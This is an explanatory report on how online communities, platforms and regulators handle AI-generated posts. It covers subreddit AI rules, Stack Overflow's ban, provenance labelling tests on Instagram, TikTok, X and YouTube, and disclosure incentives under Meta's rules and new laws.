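For *AI Rules?* (2025), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They used a language model to find the rules about AI, after refining its instructions until its answers closely matched those of human readers. The table covers English-language subreddits that appeared in both collections.

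| Subreddits | With an AI rule, July 2023 | With an AI rule, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Largest 1% | 8.4% | 17.1% |

AI rules were rare partly because most subreddits had published no rules. About 4 per cent of those with published rules had one about AI by November 2024. Subreddits with an AI rule had a median of 5,783 subscribers, compared with 354 for those that had only other rules.

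Rules about AI were also more common in communities on some subjects than on others. The researchers' figures imply that, among communities with published rules, about 20 per cent of those about art had a rule on AI, compared with 17 per cent of those about celebrities and about 1 per cent of those offering support. The celebrity rules are mostly about fake photographs, and often ban AI-generated pictures together with photoshopped ones.

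More than half of the 4,458 AI rules were outright bans, and 18 per cent called for disclosure. One community allowed AI-written salsa recipes if the poster made the salsa and photographed it. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes subreddits that limit each member to one AI-generated post a week. It also describes r/aianimeart, which accepts only AI-generated pictures, and r/aiArt, which forbids members from questioning whether a picture was made with AI.

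The most common reasons given in the rules were low quality (13 per cent), inauthenticity (12 per cent) and low effort (11 per cent). Only 3 per cent mentioned ethics. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that practical worries drive the rules more than opposition to AI in principle. But rules are short, and moderators may leave out reasons their members already know.

A missing rule is also weak evidence that a community accepts AI. Moderators tend to write rules after an incident, so a group whose members all dislike AI may never need one. Support communities have few AI rules, but *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), which studied AI-written replies in subreddits about recovery from opioid misuse, warns moderators about replies that follow a community's norms only superficially. Such a reply might express the expected sympathy without coming from someone who has been through recovery.

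### How moderators judge a post

*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025) reports interviews with 15 moderators who together ran more than 100 subreddits. The interviews took place in the summer of 2023, so they describe early experiences with ChatGPT. All 15 moderators came from communities that restricted AI. The researchers found many of them through a rough keyword search of subreddit rules, which showed AI rules in 4 per cent of subreddits overall and 20 per cent of the largest. The later study found much lower figures for the same summer, which suggests that the doubling it reports is more reliable than the exact percentages.

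Ten moderators feared that AI would reduce human contact. A moderator of r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, saw no point in arguing with an opinion that came from ChatGPT. Nine complained about quality, and eight had seen malicious uses. On r/news, someone had built up the reputation of accounts with automated comments, then used them to push a story.

Moderators recognised AI text mainly by its style. Twelve moderators looked for telltale patterns in the post, and six checked the account's history for signs such as a sudden change in how the person wrote. Four relied on their knowledge of the subject. A moderator of r/museum, for example, would be suspicious of a 16th-century French academic painter whom nobody had heard of. Six pasted posts into AI detectors, though they knew these were unreliable. One detector flagged every poem a moderator of r/WritingPrompts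 gave it as AI-generated.

These methods are hardest on newcomers, who have no history to check and haven't learned the community's style. They may also disadvantage people writing in a second language, some of whom use AI only to correct their English. The researchers were concerned that most of the moderators trusted their own judgement and seemed unaware that it could be biased.

Checking also takes much longer than posting. If someone needed ten seconds to paste an AI-generated answer and a moderator needed five minutes to check it, an hour of pasting would create 30 hours of checking. Moderators also worry about banning an innocent person, so one on r/explainlikeimfive would sometimes watch a user for a while before acting. Seven moderators shared the work with ordinary members, but this can encourage members to accuse each other.

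A large group may judge better than one moderator. Members of r/RealOrAI discuss whether pictures, videos and recordings are AI-generated, and anyone who says an item is AI-generated must explain why. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) analyses 7,945 of the subreddit's posts and their 288,277 comments. The posts average 36 comments each, far more attention than a busy subreddit could give to every suspicious post.

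### Stack Overflow's dispute over evidence

Stack Overflow's moderators banned AI-generated text on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), people were posting thousands of answers that looked right but were often wrong, and it took an expert to spot the errors. The volunteer moderators could not check every answer, so they decided to act against users instead of individual posts. They called the ban temporary because only the moderators available that weekend had agreed to it.

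On 29 May 2023 the company behind the site, which runs the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites, privately told moderators to stop suspending people for using AI. It later published the instruction (Stack Exchange, 2023). The company had run AI detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, and the detectors wrongly attributed 32 per cent of the posts to AI. From then on, moderators could accept as evidence of AI use only a user's own admission, which they were not allowed to request, or something equally obvious, such as a pasted answer that mentioned ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff.

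The company misinterpreted one of its own figures in the instruction. It warned that if moderators acted whenever either of two detectors flagged a post, about 50 per cent of the flagged posts could be human. But it had tested only old posts, presumably all written by people, so the 50 per cent could only be the share of human posts that the detectors would flag. If they flagged half of human posts and every AI post, a third of flags would be wrong on a site where half the posts were AI-generated, and 82 per cent would be wrong on a site where a tenth were.

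The company also argued that suspensions were biased. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their participation would predict, and users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. This could happen if detectors mistake the English of non-native speakers for AI output. But one commenter replied that people in some countries may use ChatGPT more, and the suspension figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

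A Stack Overflow moderator also objected that the site's moderators mostly hadn't based their decisions on detectors. If so, the company's test did not measure how often moderators were wrong. It showed only that detectors were bad, which few people disputed.

Moderators and other contributors announced a strike on 5 June 2023. In IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), Stack Overflow said that only 22 per cent of moderators were taking part. Mithical, a community member, said that the 127 strikers included most or all of the most active teams. Both claims could be true if a minority of moderators do most of the work.

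AI was not the only cause of the strike. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues studied 2,070 messages and interviewed 14 people from the network for *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025). They found that trust had been declining since at least 2019 because the company made decisions without the community. Two days into the strike, contributors also learned that the chief executive had pushed to shut down the free public copies of the network's data. The strike is therefore poor evidence of how strongly volunteers elsewhere would react to a limit on AI moderation alone.

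In August 2023 Stack Exchange withdrew the instruction and apologised. Under its interim policy, moderators could act on one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones, and had to be able to say which signs they had used if the company asked. The list of signs is secret at the moderators' request, because publishing it would help people avoid detection. As a result, someone wrongly suspended can't check the evidence against a public standard. As part of the settlement, the company began designing a test of how well moderators recognise AI text, which could supply the error rate that neither side had.

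The ban, still in force in July 2026, covers using AI to write or reword an answer. Moderators may punish anyone they believe has used AI, even if the posts are otherwise acceptable. Other sites in the network can allow AI-generated answers, but Stack Exchange requires people to cite the tool.

### Instagram's entries in the EU database

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions to the users affected and to send these explanations to a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram had tagged 9.31 per cent of its entries in this database from January 2025 to September 2026 as synthetic media. Of the tagged entries, 99.97 per cent recorded the removal or demotion of a post.

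The 99.97 per cent describes only what Instagram did to posts with this tag, most of which may have broken some other rule, such as those against scams or nudity. It does not show that Instagram removes or demotes nearly all AI-generated content, because the database leaves out posts that Instagram never acted on. The database also has no filter for labelling decisions, so the researchers could not count how often Instagram had labelled a post and left it up.

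The 9.31 per cent can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose Instagram makes 10,000 decisions in a month and tags 931 as synthetic media. If spam adds 10,000 decisions the next month, the share falls to 4.7 per cent, even though Instagram still tags 931 as synthetic media.

Comparing platforms is even harder because only two of the four studied, Instagram and X, appear to use the tag, and X's entries can't be usefully broken down. TikTok and YouTube may act on just as much synthetic media and record it under other headings.

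### Rednote and the Chinese regulator

Chinese law requires platforms to look for unlabelled AI-generated content, and both platforms and regulators publish large enforcement totals. Rednote handled more than one million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. More than 800,000 of these were accounts that AI ran automatically, and nearly 150,000 were fake posts. Because the total mostly counts accounts, it is little help in judging how well Rednote finds AI-generated pictures that ordinary people upload.

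Rednote gets nine million posts a day, so the fake posts were about one in every 7,000 over the four months. Closing automated accounts would also have prevented posts that this count leaves out, so Rednote may have achieved more than the fraction suggests.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported that a campaign had cleared 960,000 items in two months. That total combines unlabelled AI-generated content with content that had other problems. Even if every item had been an AI-generated video, the campaign would have removed about one for every 8,000 videos uploaded in China during that time. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* still found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote and WeChat in early June 2026, after another campaign had begun.

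### What a count of removals leaves out

A count of removals includes both correct and mistaken removals, and leaves out any AI-generated posts the platform missed. In this invented example, three sites each receive 100,000 posts and remove 1,000 of them as AI-generated.

| | AI-generated posts uploaded | AI-generated posts removed | Human posts removed | AI-generated posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
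| Site A | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Site B | 10,000 | 950 | 50 | 9,050 |
| Site C | 600 | 600 | 400 | 0 |

All three could announce the same total, but Site B misses most AI-generated posts, while Site C's main problem is that it punishes people who didn't use AI. A site would have to check a random sample of the posts it left up and another of those it removed to find out which situation it is in. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which found that platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of deepfakes, was similar to the first check. None of the totals from Instagram, Rednote or the Chinese regulator comes with a check of removed posts.

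Successful appeals reveal some wrongful removals, but many people never appeal. Others try to avoid being accused in the first place. In China, for example, some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that their work is human.

Changes in the number of removals over time are just as ambiguous. If removals fall, people may be posting less AI-generated work, hiding it better or posting less of everything. According to Techzine, people asked 3,862 questions on Stack Overflow in December 2025, compared with more than 200,000 a month in early 2014. Removals there could have fallen steeply even if a growing share of posts came from AI. Removals can also fall because moderators have stopped acting, as Stack Overflow told its moderators to do in May 2023.

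Some evidence suggests that rules change what people post. Seven of the 15 Reddit moderators said that AI-generated posts had decreased after they introduced rules, although one of the others pointed out that bots don't read rules. Stack Overflow tested a banner that reminded people of its ban as they began to write an answer. Stack Exchange reported in January 2024 that the banner reduced the number of posts flagged as AI-generated without significantly changing how many answers people posted. This is better evidence than the moderators' impressions because the test had a comparison group, but the banner might also have led people to disguise their AI use more carefully.

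*Unraveling the Impact* examines the ban by comparing Stack Overflow with a programming subreddit. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow were longer and received more upvotes, but people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time. The ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to tell whether the ban or ChatGPT itself reduced posting. Another study, which Lloyd and colleagues cite, found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Exchange but not in similar Reddit communities, so Stack Overflow's activity might have fallen relative to the subreddit's even without a ban. *Unraveling the Impact* also checks its results using Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, but that ban blocked access to the tool, whereas Stack Overflow only forbade people to post what it wrote.

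## What happens to provenance data when a file is uploaded

Researchers can test what a platform misses by uploading files they generated with AI and checking which ones get a label. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, did this in October 2025 and March 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did it in September 2026.

### What the generator embeds

The generator that made the picture of the woman at the market stall could have marked it in three ways that software can read. The simplest is a line of text in the file's metadata. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains standard terms for how a picture was made, and a generator can enter the one for AI-generated images, but the field contains no proof of who filled it in.

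Content Credentials can contain the same term, but in a signed record. The toolmaker's software computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that no longer matches if someone alters the file. It then signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature therefore shows who issued the record and that it belongs to this file, but as *Unspectacular Feed* notes, it doesn't establish that the content is factually accurate.

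The generator could also add an invisible watermark, which is harder for outsiders to check. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to use Google's own Gemini to look for SynthID. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for only six, and fooled all but one of them.

### What the platform reads

A signal leads to a label only if the platform checks for its format. IPTC worked out from Indicator's March results which formats each platform seemed to check. Instagram read the IPTC field but not Content Credentials, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but recognised only OpenAI's Content Credentials and not Google's, which were more complex and followed a different version of the standard. If the market-stall picture came from Meta AI, which used the IPTC field, it might have been labelled on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, whereas a picture from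 OpenAI would probably have been labelled only on LinkedIn.

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 17 AI-generated files from a wider range of tools, each meant to show a person walking down a street. Some tools made only an image or only a video. On 21 September 2026 they posted the files from an empty account with standard settings, and checked for labels 24 hours later. They uploaded only the videos to YouTube. The table shows the number of files labelled out of the number uploaded.

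| Tool | Machine-readable signals | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Content Credentials, SynthID | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/1 |
| Grok | Content Credentials | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials, SynthID (image only) | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| CapCut | Content Credentials | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| Adobe | Content Credentials | 2/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
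| Runway | Content Credentials, SynthID | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | – |
| Meta AI | Plain metadata | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | – |
| HappyHorse | Plain metadata | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| Kling AI | Plain metadata | 0/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| Luma | None | 1/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| **All** | | **14/17** | **10/17** | **7/17** | **5/8** |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent. The 59 include Luma's files, which carried no machine-readable signal. Without Luma, the platforms labelled 34 of 52, so they missed 18 uploads that carried a signal a free public tool could read. They labelled 74 per cent of the uploads with Content Credentials, but 43 per cent of those with only plain metadata.

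A platform that reads a standard doesn't necessarily read every company's version of it. X labelled files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but none from Adobe or CapCut, though all six tools attach Content Credentials. TikTok and YouTube both say they use this standard, but TikTok didn't label either OpenAI file and YouTube didn't label the videos from OpenAI and Grok. The differences IPTC described between versions might explain some of these results, but the test can't show why any particular file wasn't labelled.

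YouTube's internal detection system could have recognised the Luma video, but Instagram's label on the Luma image is harder to explain. Instagram names only Meta's own tools and industry-standard signals as its methods, and neither obviously accounts for the label. Instagram may use methods it hasn't described, or it may have found a signal that the researchers' tools missed.

The test used only one file of each kind per tool, so a single miss could be due to chance. All the uploads also came from one account over a short period, and a platform might treat a new, empty account differently from an established one. The gap between Instagram and X is large enough to take seriously, but the one between TikTok and YouTube is too small.

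### What the viewer sees

A platform can read provenance data without showing it to viewers. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helps lead C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal use. Researchers running an upload test would count this as a failure because they see only the post.

Some labels are also hard to find. In the 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, viewers could see all of TikTok's and X's labels directly, but only 82 per cent of YouTube's and 60 per cent of Instagram's. The rest were in the post's description, one or two taps away.

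A visible label usually contains much less than the record behind it. Content Credentials can identify the tool used and list later edits, but the viewer may see only the words "AI info". Some platforms show more. LinkedIn displays fields from the record, and YouTube's descriptions sometimes include a line such as "Info from OpenAI". Instagram now notifies uploaders before they post if it detects signs of AI, according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*. Uploaders can tap the notice to see the signals and sometimes the tool that added them, which should help people who didn't realise an editing app had used AI.

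### What survives the upload

Platforms usually show compressed copies of an uploaded file instead of the original. They make these copies in several sizes, so that a phone doesn't have to download a picture meant for a large screen. Metadata is stored alongside the pixels and is lost from the copies unless the platform deliberately carries it over.

Carrying over a signed record takes more work, because its fingerprint matches the original file and not the compressed copy. The platform would have to check the old signature, then sign a new record stating that it had resized the picture. A watermark doesn't require these steps, because it is part of the picture and is designed to withstand ordinary resizing and compression.

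Rijsbosch and colleagues saw this difference when they downloaded their own posts. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect. The evidence that watermarks survive is thin, though, because only four of the 17 files carried SynthID. The researchers also couldn't download every file from every platform, so they could have tested whether SynthID survived in at most nine downloads.

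Suppose the market-stall picture came from Gemini and someone posted it on X, which labelled it. A friend then downloads it and posts it on another site. The Content Credentials have probably gone, but the SynthID watermark is still there, so the new site could identify the picture as AI-generated if it had access to Google's detector. A site that reads only metadata would find nothing and treat the picture like any other.

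TikTok was the only platform that consistently put its own AI label into the files people downloaded, both as metadata and as Content Credentials. YouTube did so in some cases. If someone uploads the file to another platform, that platform can use TikTok's label even if the AI generator's own record has disappeared.

Lasting labels could also spread mistakes. If TikTok wrongly labelled a human-made video and the creator uploaded the downloaded copy to YouTube, YouTube might label it too. According to its help page, YouTube doesn't let creators remove a label based on C2PA metadata, so the creator might be unable to correct TikTok's error there. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but a platform that adds lasting labels to files ought to have a way to withdraw them.

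### Deepfakes already in people's feeds

Upload tests use fresh files with their signals intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined other people's posts to see what platforms label in practice. They randomly sampled 500 posts from their larger collection, 125 from each platform. Of these, 400 came from searches for words connected with public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and 100 came from searches for AI-related words.

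They counted a post as a deepfake if it was generated or manipulated, was realistic, resembled something that exists or plausibly could, and was likely to seem authentic to a viewer with little digital experience. The definition didn't require intent to harm, so the woman at the market stall would qualify.

Of the 43 deepfakes among the 400 risk-related posts, 14 (33 per cent) carried an AI label. The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count also included labels that creators had added with the platform's own tool. Automatic detection alone may therefore have caught fewer than 14. Labelling was more common among posts from the AI-related searches.

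The sample had only 43 deepfakes, so allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 47 per cent. With about 11 deepfakes per platform, the sample is also too small to rank the platforms. The larger collection doesn't allow a ranking either. In it, 19 per cent of risk-related posts on Instagram had AI labels, compared with 1 per cent on X, but nobody knows how many of the unlabelled posts were AI-generated.

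The researchers searched from new accounts in late August 2026 and relied on what each platform recommended, so the sample favours popular posts. The median of 160,000 views for deepfakes, including labelled ones, is therefore probably far higher than a typical deepfake gets. The sample contained only short videos from Instagram and YouTube. It also missed posts that platforms had already removed, and any fakes good enough to get past the annotators, who required clear signs before calling something AI-generated.

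Platforms could publish better figures than the current ones, which are hard to use. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts posts with the company's "AI info" label only if users interacted with the label. It doesn't give the number of AI-generated posts without the label, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of AI-generated posts are labeled.

### Whether labelling has improved

The earlier audits used two different methods, and their results can be compared only with those from audits that used the same method. AI Forensics, a research group, looked for AI-generated posts already online, while Indicator uploaded its own. The AI Forensics figures below are as Rijsbosch and colleagues report them.

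| Audit | Material | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | Posts found through common hashtags unrelated to AI | TikTok about half, Instagram under a quarter |
| AI Forensics, August 2025 | Posts by automated AI accounts on TikTok | Under half |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Deepfakes found through risk-related words on four platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 uploads to five platforms | 33% |
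| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 AI images and videos, posted to the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% |

The upload tests suggest progress. In October 2025, TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to recognise the output of their own generators. By March, according to Indicator, every platform except Instagram had improved, and Google was attaching Content Credentials more consistently.

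Instagram's labelling then seems to have improved quickly. In March it labelled 15 of the 105 files that Indicator uploaded from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September it labelled all five files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with the same companies' tools. The second sample is tiny, but a result of five out of five would be very unlikely at the March rate. The simplest explanation is that Instagram had begun reading Content Credentials, since it labelled all 11 files that carried them. Indicator also found that the device used for uploading affected the result, so part of the change could come from how each team posted its files.

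Progress is much less clear for posts found online. Rijsbosch and colleagues think labelling rates have risen since the earlier audits, and 58 per cent of the AI-generated posts they identified had a label or other visible notice. But a fifth of their sample came from AI-related searches, where labels are more common. Among risk-related posts, the rate was 20 to 50 per cent, depending on the platform, no better than AI Forensics found on TikTok in 2025. AI Forensics also counted AI hashtags in captions as labels, so its figures would have been lower under the newer method. In smaller audits around elections, including one of the 2026 French elections, AI Forensics found that most AI-generated posts were unlabelled.

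The clearer change is in who adds the labels. In August 2025, TikTok had labelled about 1 per cent of the posts by automated AI accounts, and creators had labelled 30 per cent. A year later, the platforms had added most of the labels on the TikTok and Instagram posts in the new study.

### Why toolmakers and platforms wait for each other

A label based on provenance data depends on three things. Let *s* be the share of AI-generated files whose tool embeds a signal, *k* the share of those that reach the platform with the signal intact, and *r* the share of intact signals that the platform reads and displays. The share of AI-generated files that get a label this way is

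*s* × *k* × *r*

If these are 60, 80 and 50 per cent, 24 per cent of the files get a label. If toolmakers raise *s* from 60 to 90 per cent, the labelled share rises by 12 points to 36 per cent. If the platform read only 10 per cent of signals instead of 50, the same increase in *s* would add just 2.4 points. Embedding more signals therefore achieves little when platforms ignore them, and the same is true of reading more signals when few files carry them.

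Toolmakers may lose users if they attach provenance data before their competitors do. If Instagram labels pictures from one generator but misses those from another, creators who worry that a label will reduce their likes have a reason to use the second. Platforms have a similar worry, since labels that reduce engagement also reduce their traffic.

The largest toolmakers have begun marking their files. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals, so for popular tools the main failure was on the platforms' side. New laws in the EU and elsewhere that require marking have given toolmakers another reason to continue. Smaller or freely downloadable generators may still add no signals, and the test included too few of them to show how common that is.

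The same numbers can be used to estimate how many signals disappear before upload. When every signal was intact, the platforms used a signal to label 34 of the 59 test uploads (58 per cent). If the 43 deepfakes had come from a similar mix of tools, a labelling rate of 33 per cent would mean that only a little over half had arrived with their signals. This estimate is loose because some of those labels came from creators and some posts dated from before platforms improved. Deepfake makers may also prefer tools that add no signals.

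Platforms influence which signals toolmakers choose, because a company that wants its pictures labelled has to use formats that the big platforms read. For this reason, IPTC advises AI companies to use both its plain field and Content Credentials. Indicator found that in March Meta's own generator still didn't seem to attach Content Credentials, although Meta helps run C2PA. If platforms keep discarding metadata, toolmakers will have more reason to rely on watermarks, and OpenAI and Runway already partly rely on Google's. That would make labels more durable, but it would also make everyone more dependent on a few companies' detectors, whereas anyone can check a signed record.

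IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. The September results partly support this, since each platform recognised some files that another missed. Instagram's jump between March and September also suggests a large platform can improve quickly once it decides to. However, platforms cannot read provenance data that was lost before the file was uploaded.

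### Marking camera footage instead

The opposite approach is to mark real photographs and videos. A photographer who wants a picture to be believed has a reason to keep its provenance data, while someone using a fake to deceive people has a reason to remove it. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* argues that signing photographs would let photographers prove the origin of genuine work, though a missing signature would mean only that a picture is unverified.

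Apple's version came with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains that the owner switches the camera into a special mode, and the sensor signs the raw picture before any software can change it. The phone adds signed details such as zoom and exposure, along with limits on when the picture could have been taken. If the owner later wants to prove that the picture is authentic, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make it viewable and sign the result. The owner then has a normal photo to edit freely and a reference copy that still shows what the sensor captured.

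All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so it doesn't reveal who took them. Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS and has argued for such cameras for over a decade, considers this the most reliable method so far. Apple briefed Gregory before the launch. Gregory leaves open whether Apple checks for photographs of a screen. If someone photographed an AI-generated picture on a monitor, the sensor would still accurately record the light that reached it.

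Google's Pixel phones attach Content Credentials to photographs. YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice, which appears only in a video's expanded description, certifies that nobody has altered the sound or picture. It requires recording tools that support C2PA standard version 2.1 or later.

Instagram's "camera capture" label is easier to get but narrower. KBY Technologies reports that it currently covers only photos and videos taken with Instagram's own camera. A photojournalist who uploads a photograph from a professional camera can't get one. Instagram says the label doesn't affect reach and that a post without it isn't necessarily AI-generated.

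At present, the absence of such a mark is almost no evidence that a post is AI-made. The earlier example feed had 1,000 posts, 300 of them AI-made. If cameras had marked 5 per cent of the 700 real posts, 965 posts would be unmarked, and 31 per cent of those would be AI-made, compared with 30 per cent of the whole feed.

This would change if camera marks became common. If 80 per cent of the real posts had them, 68 per cent of the unmarked posts would be AI-made, and viewers would have good reason to doubt them. But 140 of the unmarked posts would be real, and many would probably come from people with older or cheaper phones.

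## How laws and penalties make disclosure an obligation

When a file carries no readable signal that AI made it, a platform depends largely on the uploader to say so. Uploaders who expect a label to reduce their likes have a reason not to disclose. Platforms and governments have responded by requiring disclosure and penalising people and companies that don't comply.

### From an optional label to a required one

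In seven months, Instagram went from offering an optional AI label for whole accounts to requiring one for some accounts. In May 2026, it began testing an optional "AI creator" label for profiles, according to Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*. Instagram said the label wouldn't affect how widely the algorithm distributed an account's posts, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. In December, Instagram told accounts that feature an AI-generated person to add a new "AI-generated profile" label or lose their place in recommendations, which can also reduce their earnings. Creators who use AI tools but still appear as themselves don't need the label.

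Labels on single posts changed more slowly. Meta's exemption for still images lasted until December and goes back at least to an early Instagram help page. In an example Meta gave later, a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market needed a label, but a still picture of the same market did not. Meta also warned that there "may be penalties" for leaving out a required label, but told creators very little about what they would be.

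Before an optional label becomes an enforced one, there is often a period when other people expect it but can't compel it. Before the May test, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, had examined AI-generated content about the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Board urged Meta to write separate rules for AI-generated content, invest in detection and show users where media came from. Meta can decline such recommendations.

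### Meta's rule of 2 December 2026

Meta's new rule for Instagram and Facebook took effect as soon as the company announced it in a post titled *Evolving our approach to labeling AI-generated content*. Creators must label an image, video or recording if viewers could reasonably mistake it for a real one, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). The rule exempts clearly stylised work and posts with only minimal AI edits.

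When Meta finds a realistic AI-generated post that lacks a label, it can keep the post out of Explore, suggested Reels and feed recommendations, so the post may reach only people who already follow the account. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that creators who repeatedly fail to label their posts face restrictions on their entire profile or Page. Facebook also limits the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without an "AI-generated Page" tag.

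Meta notifies creators when it limits a post, and they can then add the label or ask for a review. Hutchinson quotes a statement in which Meta admits that its systems "may not always get this right".

This choice could produce false labels. A photographer whose real picture Meta has wrongly flagged can ask for a review and wait, or restore the picture's reach by declaring that AI made it. Photographers who would lose more by waiting than by accepting the label have an incentive to make the false declaration. Meta could discourage this by restoring a post's reach during the review.

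Meta also says that adding a label does not itself reduce a post's visibility, according to Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*. Labelled posts may still spread less if they get fewer likes and the algorithm favours popular posts.

The penalty applies only to posts that Meta detects, and the company acknowledges that it can't detect them all. Harrison Dupré doubts that enforcement will work. She cites Meta employees who told *The Guardian* that the company's move towards automated moderation had been a "mess", which Meta disputed.

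### When disclosure pays

A simple model shows how Meta's penalty changes a creator's choice. Let *d* be the share of engagement a creator loses by adding a label, *r* the share lost if Meta catches an unlabelled post and limits its reach, and *q* the chance that Meta catches it. A creator who discloses loses *d*. One who stays silent loses *qr* on average. Disclosure therefore pays when

*d* < *qr*, or equivalently *q* > *d*/*r*

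Carney and colleagues' TikTok study suggests that *d* is about 7 per cent. If we assume that a caught post loses 60 per cent of its engagement, the chance of detection must exceed 0.07/0.60, or about 12 per cent.

Before December, the same calculation favoured not disclosing AI use. When Instagram detected AI in an undisclosed post, it usually just added a label itself. Creators who disclosed lost *d* every time, while those who didn't lost *d* only if caught, or *qd* on average. Disclosure could therefore never win more engagement, however good Instagram's detection became.

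The value of *r* depends on where an account's audience comes from. Someone with few followers relies on recommendations and could lose nearly all of their audience, whereas a celebrity might lose little. The table gives the chance of detection above which disclosing is the better choice.

| Engagement lost if caught (*r*) | If a label costs 7% | If a label costs 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 75% |
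| 60% | 12% | 25% |
| 90% | 8% | 17% |

Creators who upload files straight from a popular generator probably face a chance of detection well above 12 per cent, since Instagram labelled 14 of the 17 files in the September upload test. The chance could be much lower for someone who has removed the signals. Only a third of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in risky contexts carried a label, and creators had added some of those labels themselves. The rule should therefore lead many ordinary creators to disclose, but people who hide their use of AI to deceive have much less reason to comply.

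Letting creators add a label after they are caught also weakens the penalty. Suppose a creator loses 10 per cent of a post's engagement before noticing the restriction, then adds the label and loses 7 per cent of the rest. The total loss is 16.3 per cent instead of 60 per cent, so disclosing at the start loses less engagement on average only if the chance of detection exceeds 43 per cent (0.07/0.163). The notice that Meta shows some creators before they publish could weaken the penalty further, because they can wait to see whether it appears before deciding whether to disclose.

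Sanctions on whole accounts, by contrast, lower the threshold. If one detection in ten led to a restriction that reduced engagement on the next 20 posts by 60 per cent, the account would lose an extra 1.2 posts' worth of engagement per detection on average (0.1 × 20 × 0.6). The threshold would fall from 43 per cent to about 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the sanction for repeat offenders may matter more than the one for a single post.

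The model leaves out some of creators' reasons to disclose. Many will label their work, whatever the chance of detection, because hiding AI use seems dishonest to them. Others have a reputation to protect, and could lose far more than 7 per cent of their engagement if followers discovered that they had concealed their AI use. The model also treats lost reach as lost engagement, though followers are probably more likely than strangers to like a post. And creators can only guess *q* from their own experience and other people's complaints.

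### Labelling law in China, the EU and California

A platform's penalties fall on the people who post. Most of the new legal duties fall on companies, though the laws divide them differently.

| Law | Who must act | Starting date | Main limits and exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling Measures | Generator companies, app stores, platforms and users | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels only where content could confuse the public; users can ask generator companies to omit them |
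| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Generator companies, and people or organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marking by older systems | People acting in a purely personal capacity |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 35 | Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU | August 2023 | Labelling is one suggested measure, not a fixed duty |
| California's AB 853 | Large generator companies, large platforms and camera makers | August 2026, January 2027 and January 2028 respectively | Text and smaller services |

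China's Measures require companies that provide AI generators to put a visible notice on content that could mislead the public, and to embed hidden metadata in all AI-generated content. The metadata must include the company's name and an identification number for the content.

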